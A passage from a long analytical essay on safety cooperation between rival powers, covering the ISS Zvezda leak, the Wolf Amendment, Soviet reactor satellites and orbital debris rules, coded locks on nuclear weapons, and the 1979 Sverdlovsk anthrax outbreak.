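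A year later Roscosmos found the leak growing again and decided to cut away a bracket to look underneath. NASA thought the method could put the structure at greater risk but could not forbid the work, so on 5 June 2026 it ordered five people into a docked Dragon capsule, ready to leave. SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026) notes that one of the five was a Russian, Andrey Fedyaev, who had arrived on the Dragon, and that Roscosmos mentioned only NASA astronauts. Roscosmos then called off the cutting and returned to taking measurements and applying sealant. NASA's order had not overruled Roscosmos, but it must have been awkward to continue the repair while most of the crew sheltered in the capsule.

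Later that month the chair of NASA's safety advisory panel called the leaks "one of the most significant safety risks of the program", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next* (2026). Zak reports in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* that by November the partners had decided to leave the tunnel closed permanently. Cargo ships now have to dock twice, first at another port for unloading and then at the port behind the tunnel, where their engines line up with the station's main axis. The first ship to follow this plan docked at the Rassvet module on 26 November, according to Wicho's *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera* (2026). The two sides adopted the plan although they had not publicly agreed on why the metal cracked.

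### Why the partnership outlasted 2014 and 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. It had little choice, because it had retired the shuttle in 2011 and from then until 2020 every American who went to the station travelled on a Soyuz.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States already had its own capsules, so NASA could have managed without Soyuz seats. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, made threats about the station's future, and his successor said in July 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024. Yet that same month the two agencies agreed to keep flying each other's crew members. They still do, because running the station requires at least one person from each agency aboard. When a Soyuz lost its coolant that December, Russia sent up an empty replacement, and NASA arranged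 for the American who had arrived on the damaged craft to escape in a Dragon if necessary.

The best evidence for why cooperation on the station survived comes from ExoMars, a joint mission to land a European rover on Mars with a Russian lander. European and Russian engineers had worked on it together for years and had contacts, shared procedures and nearly finished hardware. The European Space Agency suspended the joint mission within weeks of the invasion and ended the cooperation in July 2022, but remained Russia's partner on the station. Both projects had good working relations, but the rover could wait on the ground, while the station had people aboard and could not fly safely if half its operators left.

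The American and Russian segments depend on each other. American solar arrays supply much of the Russian segment's electricity, and American gyroscopes provide most of the control over the station's orientation. Russian engines and cargo ships maintain its altitude. When a launch-pad accident at Baikonur in November 2025 threatened the supply of cargo ships, Spaceflight Now noted that they also bring the propellant. Having both American and Russian systems can also improve safety. Satellite Today reported that the 2007 task force valued their dissimilarity because a fault that disables one type is unlikely to disable the other.

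Shared norms explain less of the partnership's survival than the difficulty of leaving it. The partnership continued even though the partners could not agree for years whether part of their station was safe. The norms made the arrangement easier to run, and the joint commission of 1994 gave engineers a place to argue that has lasted under various names through both crises. But the commission would have had little to discuss if either government could have left easily. Prestige also helped keep the partnership together, since Russia has no other station to send cosmonauts to.

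That dependence is now weakening, so the next few years will be a better test. A Dragon spacecraft has begun helping to raise the station's orbit. But NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that the United States relied on a single company for its own launches and would need its partners again if that company's rockets stopped flying. NASA plans to bring the station down in 2030. Russia has committed only to 2028, but its first deputy prime minister told parliament's upper house in October 2026 that Russia was discussing an extension to 2032, according to Kommersant's *Работу МКС могут продлить до 2032 года* (2026).

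### The Wolf Amendment

China has never been a partner in the station. A Chinese vice-minister said in 2007 that his country hoped to join, but the United States was unwilling. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. Congress has renewed it in annual spending laws since.

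The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's work with China but does not ban it completely. NASA may take part in multilateral meetings that include China. It may also work with China directly if it first consults the FBI and certifies to Congress in advance that the activity will not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials with a direct part in human rights abuses. People have sometimes read the law more strictly than it is written. In 2013 NASA officials barred Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets, and Wolf objected that the law did not cover the meeting.

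Supporters of excluding China point out that the Chinese military runs the country's astronaut programme and that China has stolen American technology. Those are serious reasons, but Russian rockets also came out of a missile programme. The difference was mostly political. In 1993 Russia was short of money, and the US government wanted Russian rocket engineers working on a space station instead of selling missiles abroad. In 2011 China was getting richer and did not need the work.

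China finished its own station, Tiangong, in 2022, so if the law was meant to hold China back, it failed. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well it has protected American secrets. Its harm to safety is clearer. In November 2025 three Chinese astronauts had to come home in the next crew's capsule because their own had a cracked window. That left three colleagues on Tiangong without a safe way back until China launched an empty capsule 11 days later. American help would not have been simple. The two stations' orbits are tilted differently, so a Dragon docked at the International Space Station could not have reached Tiangong. A rescue craft would have had to launch from the ground with a docking system known to fit. NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began discussing compatible docking systems in 1970, but NASA would now have to certify such talks with China to Congress before holding them.

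## Orbit: rules on reactors and debris that nobody can enforce

Chinese officials thought a tiny piece of debris had probably cracked the window of the Chinese capsule in November 2025. Nobody has said publicly whose debris it was. American, Russian and Chinese satellites cross the same few hundred kilometres of space above the atmosphere, and a fragment of one can threaten the others for decades. If shared danger is enough to make rivals cooperate, they should cooperate here. The rivals have agreed on rules for reactors and debris, but the rules are voluntary and no international inspector checks satellites before launch.

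### The reactor that fell on Canada

From the late 1960s the Soviet Union tracked American warships with radar satellites. They orbited at only about 270 kilometres, where large solar panels would have caused drag in the thin air, so small uranium reactors powered them. The policy analyst Aftergood counted more than 30 Soviet reactor satellites by 1989.

A satellite that low falls within weeks once its engine stops. At the end of a mission, the satellite was therefore supposed to split into three parts, and a small rocket would carry the reactor up to 900 or 1,000 kilometres, where it would stay for centuries. The most troublesome fission products, strontium-90 and caesium-137, lose half their radioactivity about every 30 years, so after 300 years, or ten halvings, about a thousandth is left.

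Cosmos 954, launched on 18 September 1977, went out of control and never climbed to a higher orbit. On 24 January 1978 it came down over Canada's Northwest Territories, scattering debris along about 600 kilometres. According to the statement of claim in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union had given no warning. Later that day the Soviet ambassador said that there should be no sizeable hazard, because the reactor was designed to be destroyed on re-entry. He offered to send specialists. The Canadians replied that they first needed answers about the reactor, which came only in March and May.

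The United States offered help within minutes. The joint search, Operation Morning Light, went on until October. All but two of the fragments the searchers recovered were radioactive, and some gave off enough radiation to kill. According to the Government of Canada's *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents*, the affected area covered 124,000 square kilometres, almost the size of England, and the searchers recovered about 0.1 per cent of the power source.

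Canada claimed compensation under the 1972 Liability Convention, which makes a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove carelessness. Whether radioactive debris in a nearly empty wilderness counted as damage was less clear. Canada argued that it did because the land had become unfit for use. The operation had cost about C$14 million, but Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as the wages of staff it would have paid anyway.

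In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million. The settlement does not mention the convention or admit liability. If the talks had failed, Canada could have demanded a claims commission, but its award would have been only a recommendation unless both sides had agreed beforehand to be bound. The Soviet Union still paid, even though its relations with the West were poor 15 months after it invaded Afghanistan. But C$3 million was a small sum to pay to end the dispute, so the payment is only modest evidence that the convention influenced the Soviet decision.

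### Two backups and their side effect

Soviet designers then added a backup. If the rocket failed to lift the reactor, the satellite would eject the fuel core so that the bare fuel burned up high in the atmosphere instead of landing in lumps. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) dates the rocket itself to this redesign, but earlier satellites of the type had used one.

| Satellite | Rocket boost | Backup | Result |
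|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Failed | None | Radioactive debris on the ground in Canada |
| Cosmos 1402, 1982–83 | Failed | Ejected the core | Fuel burned up over the South Atlantic |
| Cosmos 1900, 1988 | Controllers lost contact before they could order it | A new automatic system lifted the reactor | Reactor left at about 716 kilometres |

Cosmos 1402 split into three on 28 December 1982, according to SIPRI's *Cosmos 1402*, but its reactor stayed in a low orbit. The core re-entered in February 1983, about 1,600 kilometres east of Brazil. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in rain in Arkansas and, more than a year after re-entry, an estimated 44 kilograms of extra uranium-235 in the stratosphere. The backup spread the fuel very thinly over much of the world, so nobody had to search for lethal fragments.

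The Outer Space Institute counts Cosmos 1900 as another failure. That is a little harsh, since the automatic system did lift a reactor that had been sinking for months. But its new orbit is lower than planned and will probably decay within a century, when about a tenth of the strontium-90 and caesium-137 will be left instead of a thousandth.

Ejecting the core made people on the ground safer, but it also created debris that put other satellites at risk. Even when the boost worked, the satellites ejected their cores in the high orbit, which opened the cooling system and released droplets of liquid sodium and potassium, from a few millimetres to a few centimetres across. The Outer Space Institute reports that these droplets are the second-largest source of debris at around 900 kilometres, after fragments of broken spacecraft.

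The Soviet Union launched its last reactor in 1988. That year Roald Sagdeev and other Soviet scientists joined the Federation of American Scientists in proposing a ban on reactors in Earth orbit. The proposal may have helped end the programme, as the working-ties explanation would predict, but the alarm over Cosmos 1900 and the state of Soviet finances may also have helped end it.

### The principles of 1992

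The UN space committee took up the subject in 1978, and the General Assembly adopted the *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* in 1992. The Principles restrict nuclear power to missions that cannot reasonably use another power source. Reactors may operate on interplanetary missions, in a "sufficiently high orbit", or in a low orbit if they move to a high one afterwards. An orbit is high enough if the reactor will stay up until its fission products are only about as radioactive as the uranium and other heavy elements in it. Operators must not start the chain reaction before the spacecraft reaches its operating orbit or interplanetary path, and the design has to prevent an accidental start even if the rocket explodes or the core falls into the sea.

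Before each launch, the launching state is supposed to assess the safety of the whole mission, including the rocket, and publish the results. If a satellite malfunctions and may fall, the state should immediately tell the countries concerned what kind of reactor it carries, how much fuel could reach the ground and in what form. Canada had wanted much the same information in January 1978. The principles also confirm that compensation covers search and clean-up.

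The rule that reactors may use "only highly enriched uranium 235" as fuel has aged badly. The drafters probably wanted to keep out plutonium, which is far more dangerous if it escapes, but highly enriched uranium can also be used to make bombs. According to CSIS, an American working group listed this rule among the text's technical flaws because it excludes fuels that pose less of a security risk. The United States said it would keep following its own safety standards. The committee was supposed to reopen the principles within two years, but it has never revised them.

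No country is known to have flown a reactor since 1988, so none is known to have broken the principles by flying one. As with the early whaling quotas, such compliance proves very little. The United States had little to give up, because it had flown only one reactor, which shut down after 43 days in 1965. The principles would have been a burden on the Soviet Union in 1980, when its navy relied on the satellites, but by 1992 the satellite program had ended and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

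The *Safety Framework for Nuclear Power Source Applications in Outer Space* (2009), which the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space drafted jointly with the IAEA, is a better guide to how a government should organise itself. It covers nuclear propulsion, which the principles leave out, and missions by private companies. Under the framework, governments should have a formal procedure for authorising a launch, including a safety review by people independent of the mission, and managers should consider credible opposing views. The framework is also voluntary, and it covers only the protection of people and the environment on Earth, not astronauts, the Moon or other planets.

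### Reactors for the Moon

That omission matters now that all three countries want reactors on the Moon. POWER reports that an executive order of December 2025 set a goal of having an American lunar reactor ready for launch by 2030. In November 2026 NASA asked companies for proposals for a 20-kilowatt design, with a deadline of 21 December (Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026)). In 2025 the American target was at least 100 kilowatts. Russia plans to deliver a module in 2035, after two preparatory missions, to power the research station it is planning with China, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia targeting lunar power station by 2036*.

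The plans probably pass the test of necessity. A lunar night lasts about 14 days, so batteries replacing a 20-kilowatt reactor would have to store 20 × 14 × 24 = 6,720 kilowatt-hours. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for good batteries, they would weigh nearly 34 tonnes, while NASA wants its whole reactor to weigh less than six. The case is weaker on some high ground near the lunar south pole, where nights are much shorter. Glaser (2025) adds that the need for a lunar reactor depends on accepting certain premises about human space exploration.

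Other parts of the principles fit NASA's plans badly. The list of permitted uses does not mention the surface of the Moon. The principles require highly enriched uranium, but NASA requires fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent, for the good reason that it is less useful for weapons. The principles do not cover NASA's other reactor project, the Mars spacecraft SR-1 Freedom, because its reactor will power the engines. NASA (2026) plans to launch the spacecraft in 2028.

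Both sides say they will keep their lunar reactors switched off until they reach the Moon, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *Why are US, Russia and China racing to put nuclear reactors* (2026). This is the most important precaution, because a reactor that has never run contains almost no fission products, and a launch accident would scatter fresh uranium, which is only weakly radioactive. Any competent engineer would want this even without a UN text. The duty to publish a safety assessment is a harder test of compliance, because it requires a government to disclose information to its rivals, but neither lunar project has reached the stage at which it applies.

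### Why fragments multiply

Moving old reactors to high orbits keeps them away from people but leaves them among other debris. The Outer Space Institute points out that a collision could throw pieces of a reactor onto elongated orbits that dip into the atmosphere. Those pieces would come down long before their radioactivity had decayed.

Objects in low orbit often meet at about 10 kilometres a second. At that speed a one-kilogram fragment carries 50 megajoules of energy, as much as 12 kilograms of TNT, and can shatter a satellite into thousands of pieces. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais calculated that such collisions could eventually produce debris faster than the atmosphere removed it. A simplified equation for the number of objects *N* at one altitude is enough to show why:

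d*N*/d*t* = *L* − *N*/*τ* + *kN*²

Here *L* is the number of objects that launches add each year, *τ* is how many years an object stays up, and *k* measures how often objects collide and how many fragments result. Air drag removes objects in proportion to their number, *N*, but collisions add them in proportion to the square of that number, because twice as many objects make four times as many pairs. Once *N* exceeds 1/(*kτ*), debris keeps growing even without new launches. If objects last 10 years at one altitude and 200 at a higher one, the higher altitude reaches this threshold with a twentieth as many objects, assuming *k* is the same.

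On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian military one, Cosmos 2251, about 790 kilometres above Siberia. The crash produced some 2,000 fragments large enough to track. Nobody had warned Iridium, because the US military did not then check every commercial satellite for possible collisions. It soon began checking them all and sending warnings to operators abroad, including Chinese and Russian ones.

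### The guidelines of 2002 and 2007

Specialists from the space agencies wrote the first international debris rules. NASA and the Russian, European and Japanese agencies set up the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993, and China joined two years later. Under the committee's 2002 guidelines, operators should not deliberately break up spacecraft in orbits where the debris will last. At the end of a mission, they should vent leftover fuel, empty pressurised tanks and discharge batteries, since old rocket stages had often exploded years after launch. They should also make sure anything left in low orbit comes down within 25 years.

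The UN space committee adopted a shorter version in 2007. Because the committee started from an agreed technical text, this took about four years, far less than the reactor principles had taken. But the UN text omits the 25-year limit and asks governments only to avoid leaving objects in low orbit for a long time. A government can therefore follow the UN guidelines and still ignore the one number outsiders could use to judge its conduct.

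The limit came from earlier American practice and was a compromise over cost. Consider a satellite of 1,000 kilograms with a cross-section of 10 square metres, in a circular orbit at 800 kilometres. Its orbit sinks at a rate of

d*a*/d*t* = −*ρ* (*CA*/*m*) √(*μa*)

where *a* is its distance from the centre of the Earth, *ρ* the density of the air, *C* a drag coefficient of about 2.2, *A* its cross-section, *m* its mass and *μ* a constant for the Earth's gravity. With a typical density of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms per cubic metre, the satellite sinks by about 450 metres in the first year. The air thickens on the way down, so the fall speeds up, but the whole descent still takes close to two centuries. The estimate is rough because the upper atmosphere swells and shrinks with the Sun's activity.

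If the operator uses the last fuel to slow the satellite by 80 metres a second, one side of the orbit drops to 500 kilometres, where the air is about 60 times denser. The satellite then comes down in about 10 to 15 years. The manoeuvre takes about 36 kilograms of ordinary thruster fuel, while steering the satellite straight into an empty stretch of ocean would take about 90 kilograms.

Either way, the owner has to stop using a working satellite while it still has fuel. The owner bears the whole loss of service, while every other operator shares the benefit. This free-rider problem is worse than the one among nuclear operators because a dead satellite seldom embarrasses anyone until it collides with something.

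### Who complies

In 2021 NASA's inspector general reported that worldwide compliance with the 25-year limit was only 20 to 30 per cent. Slowing the growth of debris would require about 90 per cent. Compliance among rocket stages has improved a great deal since then, and the European Space Agency reported in 2025 that about 90 per cent of those in low orbit now met the limit.

Comparisons between countries depend on whether one counts old debris or new. In 2025, Darren McKnight of LeoLabs, an American tracking company, published a list of the 50 objects most likely to cause serious debris in low orbit. The Soviet Union and Russia had left 34 of them, China 10 and the United States 3. But China had left 21 of the 26 rocket stages abandoned in long-lived orbits since the start of 2024.

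Russia's recent record is better partly because it launches much less than it used to. The American record also makes the guidelines look more effective than they are. Most new American satellites belong to SpaceX's Starlink network, which flies at around 550 kilometres or lower, where a dead satellite falls by itself within a few years. SpaceX also had commercial reasons to fly low, since signals arrive sooner.

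The United States has gone further than the guidelines, however. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites that serve the American market, cut the time a satellite may stay in low orbit after its mission ends from 25 years to five. The following year it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite too close to the ring of communications satellites at 36,000 kilometres. A national regulator can therefore make a voluntary guideline binding on its own companies, but it has no power over foreign debris such as Chinese rocket stages.

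China has its own debris rules, modelled on the international ones, but its conduct is uneven. Upper stages of its Long March 6A rocket have broken up in orbit several times. One that had carried the first satellites of a Chinese rival to Starlink broke up at about 800 kilometres in August 2024, leaving hundreds of tracked fragments. Safely emptied stages should not break up like this. China's new satellite networks will need many more launches, so its practice over the next few years matters more than its past record.

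### Three satellites destroyed on purpose

| | China, January 2007 | United States, February 2008 | Russia, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fengyun-1C, an old weather satellite | USA-193, a failed spy satellite | Cosmos 1408, an old spy satellite |
| Altitude | About 860 km | About 250 km | About 480 km |
| Tracked fragments | More than 3,000 | Fewer than 200 | More than 1,500 |
| How long they lasted | Most were still up after 15 years | All down in under two years | Most down in about three years |

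The Chinese test produced more tracked debris than any other event in orbit. It came five years after the agencies' guidelines and weeks before a UN subcommittee agreed on its own text, which China then supported. Chinese debris experts had evidently helped to write a rule that the people running the missile programme either did not know about or did not feel bound by.

The United States said it had to destroy USA-193 because the satellite was about to fall with a tank of toxic fuel aboard. Many observers suspected that it also wanted to answer the Chinese test. It waited until the satellite was very low, as the guidelines recommend when a government thinks a break-up is necessary. The American shot shows that a military can follow the debris rule and still demonstrate an anti-satellite weapon.

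Russia's test is the strongest evidence that shared exposure is not a sufficient cause. The fragments crossed the orbit of the International Space Station, and all seven people aboard, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules. Russia's defence ministry denied that there had been any danger.

China has not destroyed another satellite since 2007, though it has kept testing interceptors against suborbital targets. This looks like a change of conduct. Foreign criticism may have contributed, but China also has more satellites of its own to lose. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on other governments to make the same promise. Russia and China, which want a treaty on weapons in space, voted against. They objected that the ban would not cover other space weapons, including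 ones in which they think the United States is ahead.

### Warnings between NASA and China

Avoiding a collision takes much less trust than limiting weapons. Each operator needs to know where the other's satellite will be and which one will move, because if both move they may hit each other. US law restricts NASA's dealings with China, but the two countries' space agencies exchanged orbital data in 2021 for their spacecraft around Mars.

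For years, when a NASA satellite and a Chinese one might collide, NASA would warn the Chinese, ask them not to move theirs, and then move its own. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, NASA's head of space sustainability, said that the Chinese agency had just initiated contact for the first time and offered to do the manoeuvre itself. The exchange needed no treaty, and it revealed nothing secret because each side could already track the other's satellite.

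Contacts over private satellites have been more contentious. In December 2021 China complained to the UN that Tiangong had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites that year. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of a collision and would have warned China if it had. In December 2025 SpaceX complained that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite, and that nobody had told SpaceX where the new satellites were going.

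## Warheads and biological laboratories: where safety was not shared

The rivals agreed on at least something in every case so far, which makes it hard to tell the explanations apart. Cases where safety was not shared are a better test. The United States helped the Soviet Union and later Russia protect their nuclear warheads but refused similar help to China and Pakistan. After anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the rivals set up nothing like WANO for laboratories.

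### Coded locks and the engineers who understand them

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The people guarding the weapon cannot set it off without a code held by senior authorities. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely because it kept weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an allied army might have seized one. The first locks were fairly simple, but later ones are complex and built into the weapon so that a thief cannot just remove them. The locks prevent unauthorised use. To prevent accidents, designers rely on other features, such as explosives that are unlikely to detonate in a fire or on impact.

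A country benefits if its rival's weapons have good locks, because thieves or mutinous troops who fired a missile could start a war that neither government wants. But explaining a lock to the rival may reveal how the country's own weapons work. A government that trusts its locks may also keep more weapons ready to fire.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), now often cited in debates about AI, Jeffrey Ding used archival records and interviews with participants to study why the United States has helped some rivals and not others. He argues that it depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple device as an idea, because once a rival's engineers know that such a lock exists and roughly what it does, they can design their own. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers can share only if each side trusts the other not to be spying. Ding's theory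 therefore applies the working-ties explanation only to complex technology.

| Case | What the rival needed | Contact between weapons engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a coded lock | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex locks and safer warheads | Growing, then restricted | Not shared |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Almost none | Not shared |
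| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safety and security | Regular | Shared |

In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. Soviet weapons later had locks too, though it is hard to establish how much the speech influenced them.

The Russian programme needed much more contact. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited its Russian counterpart in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange unclassified technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Outsiders cannot check how much safer the exchanges made Russian weapons.

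The United States gave Pakistan equipment to secure its nuclear weapons, but not locks for them. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) summarises a New York Times report that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years on securing the weapons. The money bought helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) notes that the Bush administration considered sharing the locks but decided against it. There were legal obstacles, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. They have since said they developed their own. That supports half of Ding's theory, because the basic idea had been public for decades by then and nobody needed to share it.

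### Whether four cases are enough

Ding rejects two other explanations. The first is that Washington might refuse help that could spread nuclear weapons or improve a rival's. The second is that a president who helps an enemy with its nuclear weapons can expect to be attacked for it at home. The Soviet case is good evidence against a simple version of the second explanation, because McNaughton spoke only two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

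But four cases cannot exclude either explanation, because both mostly predict the same results as Ding's theory. Russian engineers had the closest contact with Americans but also the least to learn from them. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and about 45 by China. Hecker recalls that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, while China "would clearly have more to learn". Relations with Moscow were also unusually good in 1994. Pakistan had the weakest contact, but it also faced the strongest legal objection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping any "non-nuclear-weapon State" to make nuclear weapons, a category that includes every country that had not tested one before 1967. Pakistan first tested in 1998.

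The same treaty came up in an earlier Chinese case, which falls outside the period Ding studied. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site and brought home a request for help with coded locks. Officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying that the treaty did not allow it. Their argument was weakened by the fact that China had tested a bomb in 1964 and so counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, though it had not yet joined. The case fits poorly with Ding's theory, because US officials refused before any engineers could find out whether they trusted one another enough.

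The Chinese case of the 1990s is the most informative of the four, because contact between the weapons laboratories was growing. In June 1990, a year after the Tiananmen Square killings, China let five Americans visit its test site, although it knew three of them worked in intelligence analysis. In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the main Chinese weapons laboratory, in Mianyang. He had concluded that Chinese designers relied on careful handling to keep warheads safe, and apparently had not designed them to avoid a nuclear explosion if the explosives inside went off at a single point. His hosts particularly wanted to work on warhead safety. But while the Americans were in Mianyang, the laboratory tested a new warhead design without telling them.

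Hecker recommended that a joint programme include warhead safety. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised the American scientists. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons designers.

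In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Brandt and Hecker report that independent experts disputed the accusations, but that the Chinese weapons establishment suspended its dealings with the American laboratories. An official panel had found that espionage probably helped China's designers, but also noted that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety.

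Scientists on both sides had come to want the programme resumed, but attempts to restart it failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge wanted the Energy Department to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

Ding is probably right that China and the United States lacked the trusted contact that complex safety technology requires, but this was largely because officials in Washington had kept it from developing. The underlying cause was therefore political, and it took effect by keeping ties weak. Weapons scientists may also cooperate on things other than safety. Hecker finds signs of Chinese–Russian cooperation from 1992 onwards, mostly on science useful for weapons rather than on protecting them.

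### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, is a city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners in Soviet times. In early April 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility there, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Machinery ran for several hours without it, and anthrax spores drifted over the southern part of the city.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man. The true toll may be higher, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses' estimates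 of about 105 deaths and an article that suggested as many as a thousand.

Soviet officials said that people had eaten meat from infected animals. Soviet doctors who presented this account abroad in 1988 reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. In 1979, the authorities had acted in line with this explanation by putting up posters against uninspected meat, burning meat from the south at checkpoints, and having police shoot stray dogs.

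They also gave out antibiotics and offered vaccination to 59,000 people, but only after doctors had identified the disease. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, when at least 14 people had already died, according to the dates in Meselson's study. If the facility had warned the city's doctors at once, prompt antibiotics for the about 7,000 people living in the most exposed area would probably have saved many lives. Soviet secrecy harmed Soviet citizens most, as it had in the 1975 reactor accident at Leningrad.

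American intelligence agencies soon concluded that the spores had come from Compound 19. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, was sceptical. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that he met Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and helped to arrange their American tour in 1988, when he called the meat story "completely plausible". Contact between scientists had made a false account more credible. NASA could check Bushuyev's account of the Soyuz 11 deaths against flight data, but Meselson had no independent data from Sverdlovsk.

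Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As Russia's president, he told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the accusations were true. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Meselson's team reached the city in June.

The team interviewed families about where each victim had been in the days before the first illness. It had home and workplace locations for 66 patients, living and dead, and 60 of these patients fell within a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. To find the date, the team relied on five army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the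 wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in less than two per cent of observations during the rest of April. Contaminated meat would not explain why the human and animal cases lay along the wind's path.

Meselson's team thought less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak, which would be consistent with legal vaccine research. American weapons specialists thought pounds must have been released. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports no sign of genetic engineering in bacteria from two victims, but an ordinary strain can also be a weapon. The paper describes Compound 19 as a spore production facility, as did Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who defected.

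### Why no laboratory regime followed

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but allows research on defences against them. Chernobyl embarrassed the Soviet government, but running a reactor was legal, whereas an honest report on Sverdlovsk would have exposed a banned weapons programme. The Soviet government responded by moving production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton put the plant's capacity at 300 tons of spores in 220 days.

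Other governments also had little reason to offer help. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, and the spores reached no other country, so Americans had much less reason to fear for their own safety than Swedes had after Chernobyl. A contagious germ would better test whether shared exposure leads to shared safety rules. In 1977 an influenza strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It closely resembled strains from about 1950, so many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. No shared regime followed that outbreak either, but the disease was fairly mild and nobody established its origin at the time.

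Civilian laboratories did get common guidance in 1983, when the World Health Organization published its first biosafety manual. But the manual was advisory and gave nobody a right to enter a military site.

The United States, Britain and Russia tried to arrange such access in September 1992. Under their joint statement, visitors would go first to Russian sites not run by the defence ministry and then, by agreement, to military ones. Russians would make similar visits in the West. The early visits took place in 1993 and 1994 and included one to an American plant owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments could not agree on rules for the military sites, and the process gradually stopped by about 1996 without Western inspectors entering Compound 19.

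One obstacle was Russia's demand for equal treatment. Western governments thought that only Russia had recently run a weapons programme, and their drug companies did not want Russian visitors near commercial secrets. Visits could also raise suspicions without settling them, because a fermenter for vaccines can also grow anthrax. The larger obstacle was that the Russian military had not accepted Yeltsin's admission, and the people running the laboratories could refuse to cooperate even when the president had given permission. Yeltsin complained in 1992 that some of his own experts had done "everything possible to prevent me from learning the truth". In 1998 a senior defence ministry official was still denying a military release, and said that his computer analysis had rated sabotage, intended to discredit the institute, as the most likely cause.

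### The same governments in civil and military work

Gorbachev's government admitted the fault in Chernobyl's control rods in 1987, yet in April 1988 Soviet doctors were still telling American audiences that tainted meat had caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Gorbachev was in power and the thaw was under way in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the reactor was civilian, while the anthrax work was military and illegal.

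Similarly, the Cox report ended contact between US and Chinese weapons laboratories, but the two countries' nuclear regulators kept working together, and a US commissioner visited China in spring 2001. Westinghouse, which had a paying customer, finished its repair at Qinshan weeks after the report came out. No foreign buyer inspects a warhead or an anthrax plant before paying for it, so a weapons designer does not lose a sale by keeping a fault secret.

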